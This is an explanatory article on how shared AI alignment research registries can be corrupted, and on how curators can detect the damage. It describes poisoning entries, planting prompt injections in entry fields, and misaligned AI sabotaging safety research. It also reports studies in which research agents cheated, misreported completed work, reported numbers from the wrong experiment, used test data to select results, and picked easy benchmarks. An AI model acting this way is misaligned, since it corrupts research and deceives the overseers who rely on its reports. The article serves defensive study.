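# Poisoning and manipulation of shared alignment research registries

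## What an alignment research registry is and how it can be corrupted

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of this work is experimental. A team trains a model in a new way and measures whether it behaves better, or builds a tool for detecting deception and tests whether it catches any. Many attempts fail, and knowledge of the failures tends to stay in the team's notebooks, chat channels and memories.

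An alignment research registry is a shared, structured record of attempts at alignment research, which people and AI systems can query. Each *entry* holds a claim, the evidence for it, its source, the contributor's name and a *status* (the approach worked, it failed, or the question is still open). A *curator*, who may be a person or an AI system, admits, edits, ranks and removes entries. A researcher choosing a project could look up what others have tried. A *research agent*, an AI system that searches, runs experiments and writes up findings with little human help, might do the same hundreds of times a day. A false entry can keep misleading both long after someone wrote it.

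### Why people want a record of failures

The published literature is a poor guide to what does not work. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, a large replication project confirmed about 36 of 100 studies. Assuming that papers in the field present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan gives no figure for alignment research, but the gap there is probably positive too, since alignment researchers also gain little from writing up what went wrong.

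Unreported failures waste more effort when AI agents do the research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents built on similar models and reading the same public data will tend to have the same ideas. If one of those ideas leads nowhere and nobody reports it, many agents will pursue it separately. Agents can also write up their failures automatically and with little effort, a task few human researchers would bother with.

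Some evidence suggests that a store of failures helps. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, had a curator agent turn what each failed attempt left behind into a short record. Before proposing an experiment, the next research agent had to mark every record as adopted or rejected and give a reason. On 38 scientific coding tasks, a second attempt without any record passed 12 (31.6%), the same as the first attempt, and a second attempt with one record passed 14 (36.8%). A difference of two tasks is weak evidence. Wang's other test found a larger effect on an even smaller sample, three open research problems about a pair of wave equations. Agents solved none of them without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures.

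In one of those runs, the agent took the strength of a damping term straight from a failure record and dropped two alternative methods because the records ruled them out. Registries are meant to be used this way, but this also makes them vulnerable, because an agent that trusts the records has little reason to retest a wrong number or a method that someone has wrongly ruled out.

### What exists today

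The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is the broadest map of the field. It groups about 800 links by research agenda, in a dataset anyone can download. An agenda's entry typically gives its rationale, critics, funders and outputs. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field. They also track work that did not succeed, but the entries have no separate field for failures. For example, Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, appear only as a title in the company's list of outputs, so a program searching for failures would have to infer them from the titles.

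Other collections have the same limitation. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* holds 14,271 machine-readable documents with authors, dates and full text, but has no field for whether an approach worked. LongtermWiki's *Knowledge Base* scores the quality of its pages out of 100, but doesn't rate the methods they describe.

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* described something closer to a registry. Researchers would submit their protocol before running an experiment, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the result whatever it was. Automated researchers could then learn from thousands of small negative results that no human would have time to read. Scher's list of drawbacks is longer than the list of benefits:

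- A failed attempt is close to worthless as evidence unless the team was competent, so somebody has to review submissions, and the people able to do that may have better uses for their time.
- Private work would stay out, and the scheme needs many researchers to take part.
- Including hazardous research would draw attention to it, while omitting it could leave a visible hole for a novice to fill. (Scher concedes that this objection would count against any clear map of the field.) A researcher who pre-registers might also feel bound to publish something dangerous, and silence after registering would be a hint in itself.
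- Researchers might bunch together by following up one another's entries, though they might also spread out, because they would no longer all try the same bad idea first.
- Writing up negative results may cost more than it returns.

Scher concluded that the database did not seem a very good idea, and suggested small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers. AI-written reports have since weakened the objection about cost but strengthened the one about competence, because many machine-written reports of failures need far more checking than a few human-written ones. Separately, *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for planning and pre-registering AI evaluations and for documenting departures from the plan. The protocol guides individual evaluations and does not provide a shared store of results.

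A working prototype, the *Negative Result Repository*, shows what machine-made failure records can look like. Its developer took 21 small machine-learning experiments that an AI system ran in one session and converted each of the 18 failures into a structured record of what changed, how far the result fell and what kind of failure it was. A program compares each new proposal with these records and returns "proceed", "caution" or "avoid". It returned "avoid" for a further increase in the learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes in training) because all four earlier increases had failed, which seems fair. It also returned "avoid", with a success probability of zero, for residual connections, a standard way of wiring a neural network, because the one earlier attempt had crashed. The developer counts this recommendation as correct, but a crash usually comes from a fault in the code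 and doesn't show whether the wiring would have helped. Such a record is a *false dead end*, one that marks an approach as failed when the approach works or never had a proper test. The developer has not yet run the tool inside a live research loop.

No field-wide, machine-readable registry of alignment results and failures appears to be in operation as of December 2026. A 2026 forum post, *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere*, reviewed existing maps, feeds and lists and found none that paired research questions with live progress on each. Some companies keep smaller shared records internally, such as the survey and forum that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers use. Most of the evidence on how a registry can go wrong must therefore come from comparable systems: question-answering tools that read from document stores, the shared memories of AI agents,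 and older scientific databases.

One of the closest comparisons to an alignment research registry is Thomas Bloom's database of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, which gives each problem a machine-readable status. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 open or unresolved. Some statuses have been wrong without any tampering. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of these years before. "Open" had meant only that the curators knew of no solution. For 318 of the problems, there is a solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, but few alignment results can be checked in a similar way.

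### The fields of an entry

Chauhan proposes that a record of a null result should include the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, a link to the pre-registration and the *provenance*, meaning where the entry and its data came from and who changed them. Wang adds fields that the curator must fill from fixed lists: the layer at which the attempt failed (code, method, hypothesis or measurement), how far the failure extends, how conclusive it is, and what the next agent should do. The layer field would have helped with the residual connections, since a curator would have had to file the crash under code.

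A hypothetical registry has 1,600 entries, somewhat more than the Erdős database. Of these, 480 are marked "worked", 800 are marked "failed" and 320 are marked "open". One of them, entry 0412, concerns a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity.

| Field | Content of entry 0412 |
|---|---|
| Claim | A linear probe trained on short factual lies also detects deception in long agent tasks |
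| Status | Failed |
| Protocol | Train the probe on 2,000 true and false statements; run it on 400 deceptive and 400 honest transcripts of long tasks |
| Evidence | The probe flagged 36 of 400 deceptive transcripts (9%; 95% confidence interval 7% to 12%) at a false-alarm rate of 5% |
| Layer and degree | Method; contradicted |
| Scope | One open-weight model with 8 billion parameters; no test on larger models |
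| Recommended action | Change method: train on transcripts of long tasks |
| Pre-registration | Link to the plan of 3 March 2026 |
| Source | Links to the technical report, code and raw transcripts |
| Contributor | Research agent R-17, under a university group's account |
| Provenance | R-17 wrote the entry on 2 April 2026; a human curator admitted it on 9 April; no later edits |

Flagging transcripts at random with the same false alarm rate would have caught 5% of the deceptive ones, so the probe did only slightly better than chance.

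### How an entry reaches a model

The usual way for a language model to consult a registry is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question. It works like this:

1. In advance, a program cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
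2. When a question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too, and scores each passage by its closeness to the question. A common score is cosine similarity, $\frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$ for question $q$ and passage $d$, which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
3. The program copies the closest few passages into the prompt, alongside the question.
4. The model writes an answer from that prompt.

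Alignment researchers already use tools of this kind. *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, by Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, describes one that indexes the Alignment Research Dataset this way and has ChatGPT write the answers. The later *AI Safety Chatbot* builds on their work and regularly fetches new articles from selected sources, so a new post on one of those sources can appear in answers without anyone retraining a model.

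The third step gives a single entry its influence. One entry is 0.06% of the example registry, but if the program fetches five passages, that entry can be a fifth of what the model reads on the question. Similarity doesn't show that an entry is true, and it can be an unreliable guide to relevance. When the developer of the *Negative Result Repository* searched for failures related to a higher learning rate, the top result was an earlier increase in the learning rate, with a score of 0.976. The next two results were a doubling of the network's filters and a change of activation function. The three other failed learning rate increases were not in the top three.

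A registry's contents can also reach a model through training, because developers train models on large amounts of public text, which could well include a public registry. The description of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* warns anyone training a model on it that posts from the forum LessWrong overweight doom and existential risk. A model may retain a claim from training without its entry number, status or contributor. After a correction to entry 0412, RAG systems fetch the new text as soon as they rebuild their index, but a model trained on the old text keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

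### Error, poisoning, prompt injection and manipulation

Entry 0412 could mislead its readers in several ways, which call for different defences.

Suppose first that agent R-17 read the activity of the wrong layer of the network. The probe was never fairly tested, so the entry is a false dead end caused by honest error.

*Poisoning* means adding or altering stored content so that later readers reach a false conclusion. If someone changes "36 of 400" to "364 of 400" and the status to "worked", the entry becomes a *false success*, and a company that relies on it might install the probe as its main safeguard against deceptive agents. A model that passes on the altered figure has not malfunctioned, because the error is in its source.

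*Prompt injection* gets an AI reader to follow an attacker's instructions rather than believe a false claim. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In a registry, the untrusted input is the text of an entry. An attacker could leave every number in entry 0412 correct and add a sentence to the protocol field instructing any AI reader to recommend linear probes and ignore other entries on the subject. A filter that removes instructions would catch that sentence but miss the poisoned "364 of 400", which is a claim and contains no instruction.

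Someone can manipulate a registry without adding a false statement, by changing the ranking, omitting results or deleting entries. A curator might move entry 0412 from third place to thirtieth, so that an agent that reads only the top five concludes that nobody has tried the idea. A company might test its probe on six models and submit an entry only for the one on which it worked. Or somebody might delete entry 0412, and a year later another group would spend three months repeating the experiment. Chauhan gives an example from psychology, the theory that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use. Early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories later found little sign of the effect. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could write a persuasive, well-referenced research proposal without inventing anything. Such absences are harder to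 catch than false entries, which a reader can at least check.

### Carelessness, motive and misaligned AI

Careless contributors, whether people or AI systems, write up broken experiments, overstate the scope of a result or copy a figure wrongly. A research agent with a fault in its code can repeat the same mistake in every entry it writes, so these errors are not always random.

Other contributors have a motive to mislead. Carro and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good, for instance by reporting only the benchmarks on which they do well. In a registry, the same incentive would favour reporting false successes for a company's own safety method, and perhaps false dead ends for a competitor's. Outsiders may have motives too. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* raises the worry that a public database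 would help people strategising against the AI safety community. It considers restricting access, though its author suspects this would be tricky and possibly counterproductive.

The third source is a *misaligned AI system*, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help with safety research, and UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that misaligned behaviour in that work could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A misaligned system with permission to write to a registry could lead researchers to abandon a sound method of detecting deception by marking the method as failed, without sabotaging any experiment directly. A false "failed" in entry 0412 looks the same whether a bug, a competitor or an AI system put it there, so a curator has to check the evidence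 behind an entry even when the contributor seems to have no reason to lie.

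## Estimating what a false entry does to later research

The harm from a false entry depends on how closely researchers follow the registry and how soon an experiment exposes the error. The best evidence on both points comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which built the closest thing so far to a working alignment registry and let AI agents do research with it. The paper did not test poisoned entries, so its results are only indirect evidence of the harm.

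### A working registry in miniature

The August 2026 study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). For each failure, four librarian agents first searched the web and read papers. One covered general safety training methods, another covered methods aimed at that failure, a third covered the failure's causes and the pitfalls in measuring it, and the fourth covered recent related work. For each method they found, the librarians added a structured entry to a shared survey. Each entry included an explanation of the idea, the conditions under which it would and would not help, and a recipe detailed enough to reproduce, including the training settings.

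Five research agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its first choice. It used that method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and its code to a forum that the other four could read. Agents could also add entries to the survey as they went. Each round was a fresh session, so an agent's only information about its team's earlier work came from its own notes file and the shared record.

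The score measures how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closes. For one benchmark, the fraction closed is

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, and a method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified. By Anthropic's count, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

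Several checks guarded against cheating in the posted results. An agent had to write its report before training, and the system froze the text under a permanent identifier, so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the report and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the report left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. Approval applied only to that exact code. After the runs, another monitor scanned the transcripts and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as the best method for the failure it targeted, and only one reached the top three of a leaderboard. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents were not trying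 hard to avoid detection.

All these checks apply to the methods that agents ran. Chen and colleagues describe no similar check on the survey, whose entries summarise papers from the open web. A false claim in one of those papers could therefore have entered the survey and reached all five research agents.

### How closely agents follow a shared record

To see which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy work with some parts removed and compared the best scores over the first 150 methods.

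| Setup | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| Saved literature review, no internet | 29.4% |
| No literature review, no internet | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, and removing the literature review lowered it by nearly nine. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these gaps. The team with a saved review and no internet beat the full system by 6.1 points, about the size of the forum's apparent effect. Much of that gap is probably noise, since losing the internet is unlikely to help research that much. The test also removed the forum and the leaderboard together, so we can't tell whether any drop came from losing colleagues' findings or just the ranking.

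A similar test in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gave mixed results. Its nine agents share their current best program, a log of all results and a "dead-end registry" of failed directions. One version removed the agents' comments on one another's work, and another removed both the comments and the shared record. On a task about communication between cells, removing the comments lowered the score from 0.924 to 0.908, and removing the record as well lowered it to 0.435. But on two drug-discovery tasks, agents with neither scored higher than agents with only the record (0.853 against 0.819, and 0.784 against 0.714). Noise may explain some of this, but a shared record evidently doesn't help on every task.

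The agents' choice of methods is stronger evidence that earlier work influences them. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods in the August study followed one line of earlier work, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. If they are right, a false entry about the leading method could affect nearly every project on the subject. But the agents all ran on the same model, which had probably been trained on much of this literature, so they might have converged without the survey.

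Other systems show the same dependence. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents took both their problems and their techniques from a collection of papers they had assembled, and could not build on results outside it. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), agents that shared a preprint server improved on earlier techniques without being told to.

The way a registry displays its entries also matters. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI workers an append-only record and no assigned tasks. The workers had to set the initial weights of a language model using other models, without training data. Over nearly 12 days they published 1,703 contributions and cited earlier negative results when choosing what to try. They also concentrated on the leading results. Of 232 results that set a new best score, 194 drew follow-up work from another worker within six hours.

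After five days, more than a third of all activity concerned one cluster of similar ideas, and progress had stalled. Zhang and colleagues added views that showed the crowding and the neglected branches, and told eight of the workers to read them first. The next day, 86% of those workers' descriptions mentioned the new views, up from under 1%. Within three hours of the restart, one of these workers set a new best score by changing a neglected part of the network. The new views and instructions were introduced together, so it is unclear which had more effect. Most of the group changed how it chose experiments, even though no one had altered an entry.

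### What an objective score can correct

However, the August study also found that an agent's starting point made little difference. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started one run from each. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then try to improve it, but after giving it a fair try, they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

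A further test on jailbreaks compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each of the five agents. With seven runs of each kind, the differences were within the margin of error. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but lost that advantage after about 20 methods.

This suggests that an objective score can help an agent recover from a poor start. An agent that begins with a weak method sees a low score within the hour and tries something else. A false report of success in the survey might then waste a few rounds of work but do no lasting damage.

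This comparison is limited evidence about the effect of false entries. The human ideas were sincere proposals that had passed expert review, so they are a poor stand-in for false claims. Both groups of runs also drew on the same kind of literature survey, so a false entry in that survey could have misled both equally without showing up in the comparison.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, found that starting points did matter. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Agents each given a different direction improved faster and had higher final scores than agents given none, which soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training. The two studies used different models and different tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

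A score also corrects only the errors that it measures. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning that it made the model worse on the second. An entry claiming that this method prevents prompt injection would be a false success, even though the experiment was genuine. Much alignment research has no agreed benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such research.

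### Why false dead ends last longer

A false success encourages people to use the method, which also tests it. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the agents' best methods closed 78% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. When the team tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have learned its limits at that stage.

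Some research makes this kind of test almost automatic. The winning program in Zhang and colleagues' run was a chain of 73 modules, each of which loaded the one before it, so every new experiment reran the earlier work. Prominent errors are also easy to spot. One worker posted an untested hypothesis with a placeholder score of −1. Lower scores were better, so the hypothesis went straight to the top of the rankings. The developers removed the score and changed the server to reject scores on untested hypotheses.

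A registry entry that wrongly marks an approach as a dead end discourages the experiment that would expose the error. The agents in Gao and colleagues' system may not propose anything within a range that the dead-end registry has ruled out, unless they state what differs from the earlier failure. This prevents a lot of wasted work when the entry is right, but if it is wrong, the lack of later successes can look like confirmation even though nobody has tried again.

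The same system shows how an ordinary wish to avoid false successes can produce false dead ends. All of its agents build on the current best program, so one undeserved promotion spoils every later comparison, a problem that Gao and colleagues call "champion pollution". To prevent it, they measure σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs with different random seeds, and apply this rule:

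- If a change improves the score by more than 2σ, accept it.
- If it improves the score by 2σ or less, run it again with a new seed, and accept it only if both runs show an improvement.
- If it doesn't improve the score, reject it without a second run.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the current best program's score is exact. A change that truly harms performance by 1σ has a 2.6% chance of acceptance. A change that truly improves performance by 1σ has a 27% chance of rejection, including a 16% chance of rejection after only one run. The rule is sensible for a team that wants to protect its best program. But if helpful and harmful changes of this size were equally common, a registry that copied those rejections as "failed" would take in about ten false failures for every false success.

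Accurate results can also create false dead ends when they are recorded with too little context. In one restricted test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues let agents use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Agents limited to public data closed 6.0% of the gap, and agents that could also use the model's own answers closed 4.5%. A reader who saw only those two results might well mark self-generated data as a failure. But when the agents could also add a term that held the model close to a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and the unrestricted team, which relied heavily on self-generated answers, eventually reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, but together they show how a method can fail in one combination and succeed in another.

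The scoring formula can hide a partial success in a similar way. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on a second and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 37% but a geometric mean of zero. If the entry recorded only the geometric mean, the method would look like a complete failure.

False successes are not always safer than false dead ends, though, because using a faulty method reveals the fault only if its failures are visible. A company that installs a faulty deception probe may see no alarms and conclude that its agents are honest. In that case, the false success could go uncorrected for as long as a false dead end and do more damage.

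### How much a failure entry should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate the effect of one entry on a reader's beliefs. Suppose that an approach has a 20% chance of working. If it works, a team that tries it will still report failure 30% of the time, because of bugs, bad settings or bad luck. If it does not work, the team will report failure 95% of the time. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the calculation. After one failure entry, the chance that the approach works is

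$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.06}{0.82} \approx 7\%.$$

The entry should carry less weight if the team was not competent, as Scher pointed out. If a team would report failure 95% of the time whether or not the approach works, its report provides no evidence, and the estimated chance that the approach works should stay at 20%. An invented entry also provides no evidence, but a reader who can't tell it from an honest one will still lower the estimate to 7%.

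Several entries can mislead more than one. In terms of odds, each independent failure multiplies the odds that the approach works by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. The odds start at 0.25 (a 20% chance), and three failures bring them down to

$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.008,$$

which is a chance of about 0.8%. That is correct if three teams ran separate experiments and made their mistakes independently. If all three entries copy one run, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is still 7%. The reader has then underestimated it by a factor of about nine. Separate experiments by agents that share a model fall somewhere in between, since they may share the same mistakes.

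A reader who is unsure whether the entries are copies can allow for both possibilities. Let $r$ be the probability that all three come from one run. The probability of seeing three failure entries is then

$$0.3r + 0.3^3(1-r)$$

if the approach works, and

$$0.95r + 0.95^3(1-r)$$

if it does not. With $r = 0.2$, the chance that the approach works comes out at 2.3%, and with $r = 0.5$ it is 4.3%. So even a modest suspicion of copying should make the reader much less confident that the approach is dead.

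The difference can decide whether anyone tests the approach again. A new test would detect a working approach 70% of the time. If the approach has a 7% chance of working, the test succeeds about one time in 20, so it is worth running if a working approach would be worth more than about 20 times the cost of the test. At 0.8%, the approach would have to be worth more than about 180 times the cost. An approach worth 50 times the cost is therefore worth testing again after one failure entry, but a reader who mistakes three copies of that entry for independent evidence will drop it.

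The same error rates give a rough estimate for the whole example registry, which has 480 entries marked "worked" and 800 marked "failed". Suppose each entry records a separate attempt and contributors report every result. If a share $p$ of the approaches really work, the share marked "worked" should be $0.7p + 0.05(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 480/1,280 gives $p = 0.5$, higher than the 20% assumed for the single approach above. Of the 640 approaches that work, 30% would be wrongly marked "failed", giving 192 false dead ends. Of the 640 that do not work, 5% would be wrongly marked "worked", giving 32 false successes.

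On these assumptions, a curator who reran 50 randomly chosen "failed" entries would recover about eight working approaches, even though the reruns would miss some. Rerunning 50 "worked" entries would expose about three false successes.

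## Errors that careless people and AI systems add

The estimate of 32 false successes in the example registry assumed that contributors wrongly report success for 5% of the approaches that don't work. Nobody has measured that rate for alignment research. But several studies have compared what AI research agents report with what they did, and found frequent errors that can be explained without any motive to deceive.

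### Reports that do not match the experiment

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists with ties to US national laboratories to propose follow-ups to 15 existing papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, no time limit, and instructions that listed everything the grader would check, including whether every number could be traced to a log. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, compared the 135 resulting papers with the agents' files and found integrity defects in 114.

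Most of the defects were mismatches between the write-up and the work. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Many papers had more than one defect. Only two papers contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

The count of 114 failed papers depends on the grader and on a strict standard, under which a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for *Beyond fabrication*, it passed 12, while the original grader had passed 6. Newer models did much better than older ones. Of the 15 papers GPT-6 Astra wrote, 11 passed, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six agents. The papers that failed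 came from longer runs, but that link disappears after controlling for the agent and the task. A curator therefore learns more from knowing which agent wrote an entry than how long it worked.

Lee and colleagues also read the transcripts of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs, which took its list of expected runs from the launch script. So the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned experiments. A curator could have spotted this by comparing the list of runs with the original plan.

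Wrong numbers are harder to spot because most of them are real numbers from somewhere else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another credited its new method with the baseline's score. Curators therefore can't catch most of these errors by searching the files for the reported number, a check that missed about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers.

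To do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks the label as well as the value:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper, $C$, with the words in the entry's label and file path, $E$, and computes the score $\frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\sqrt{|C|}}$, which is higher when they share more words.
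3. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It accepts the reported number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

For example, one agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Its files held 0.87487 under the same name. This match scored 0.38, and the program accepted it. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not accept it.

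Of the 85 numbers that the program accepted, 78 were correct. But it accepted only about a third of the correct numbers, and most of those it did not accept were also correct, so a curator should treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely, never as proof of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that belonged elsewhere. The two methods work best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were correct.

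Entry 0412 in the example registry links to its raw transcripts, but checking "36 of 400" this way would also require the names of the run and file it came from.

### Selected results

An agent can also mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which each take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and used it to test for four faults.

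The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 that included the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the earlier scores were hidden. A curator should be suspicious of an entry that gives no reason for its choice of benchmarks, especially if earlier methods already scored well on them.

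To check whether two AI systems were using the test answers, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. No valid method should then have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system used the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect scores in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, after using only part of the data or generating its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. The finished papers often didn't mention the change. Two clear warning signs are a score higher than the data allow and a test set in the logs that differs in size from the one in the entry.

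For the third test, the researchers offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look better. They found no sign that either system favoured the one that looked better, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one of the measures in all 20 runs where that measure came first in the instructions, and usually reported both when the other came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as training loss, instead. A curator can catch such choices by comparing the measure in the entry with the one in the plan.

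The last fault, reporting only the best run, was the most serious. Each system has an internal scorer used to select which experiments to take further. Luo and colleagues gave the scorer five candidates and swapped their test results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test data to pick a winner, which makes the winner's test score too high.

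This kind of selection can greatly increase the number of false successes. Suppose that a method does not work, but each variant of it has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. If a contributor tries $n$ independent variants and reports only the best, the chance of a false success is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 23% for five variants and 64% for twenty. The sign is a log that contains more runs than the entry mentions.

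Few of these faults are visible in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its accuracy on data leakage rose from 46% to 80%. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, so accuracy may differ on faults that occur naturally. A newer model would probably do better.

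Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one entry in ten had a fault, more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. An auditor with this error rate is useful for choosing which entries a person should read, but it should not reject entries by itself.

### Claims wider than the evidence

A contributor can report a result correctly and still file a false entry by leaving out the conditions under which it holds. This could easily happen with the study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000. The table compares an entry that a careless contributor might file with one that the evidence supports.

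| Field | Careless entry | Supported entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI agents have solved weak-to-strong supervision and outperform human researchers | A method found by AI agents closes most of the gap on a chat-preference task |
| Status | Worked | Worked, within the scope below |
| Evidence | 0.97 of the gap closed, against 0.23 for humans | 0.97 on held-out data, after unlimited scored attempts; 0.23 for four published methods tuned by two people over seven days |
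| Scope | Language models | One pair of small models (0.5 and 4 billion parameters); the method also carried over to mathematics and code |
| Related results | None | A second method carried over to mathematics but failed on code; one that closed 0.78 of the gap gave no clear gain on a production model |
| Recommended action | Adopt the method | Test it on new datasets and larger models |

The careless entry contains no invented numbers, but its comparison with humans is misleading because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. The entry also suggests that the best method would work anywhere, but Wen and colleagues' production test used a different method.

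The supported entry mentions that the agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, because unlimited attempts weaken the evidence. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out some of the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into something closer to a practice set, and they recommend checking the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

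A harder test of the same kind may not expose an overbroad claim. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found methods that exploited quirks of the data, such as the most common answer to a problem often being correct. These methods also scored well on the harder questions meant to expose such tricks. A curator should therefore suspect an overbroad claim when an entry names no model or dataset, or when its score comes from the same test that the contributor used to choose the method.

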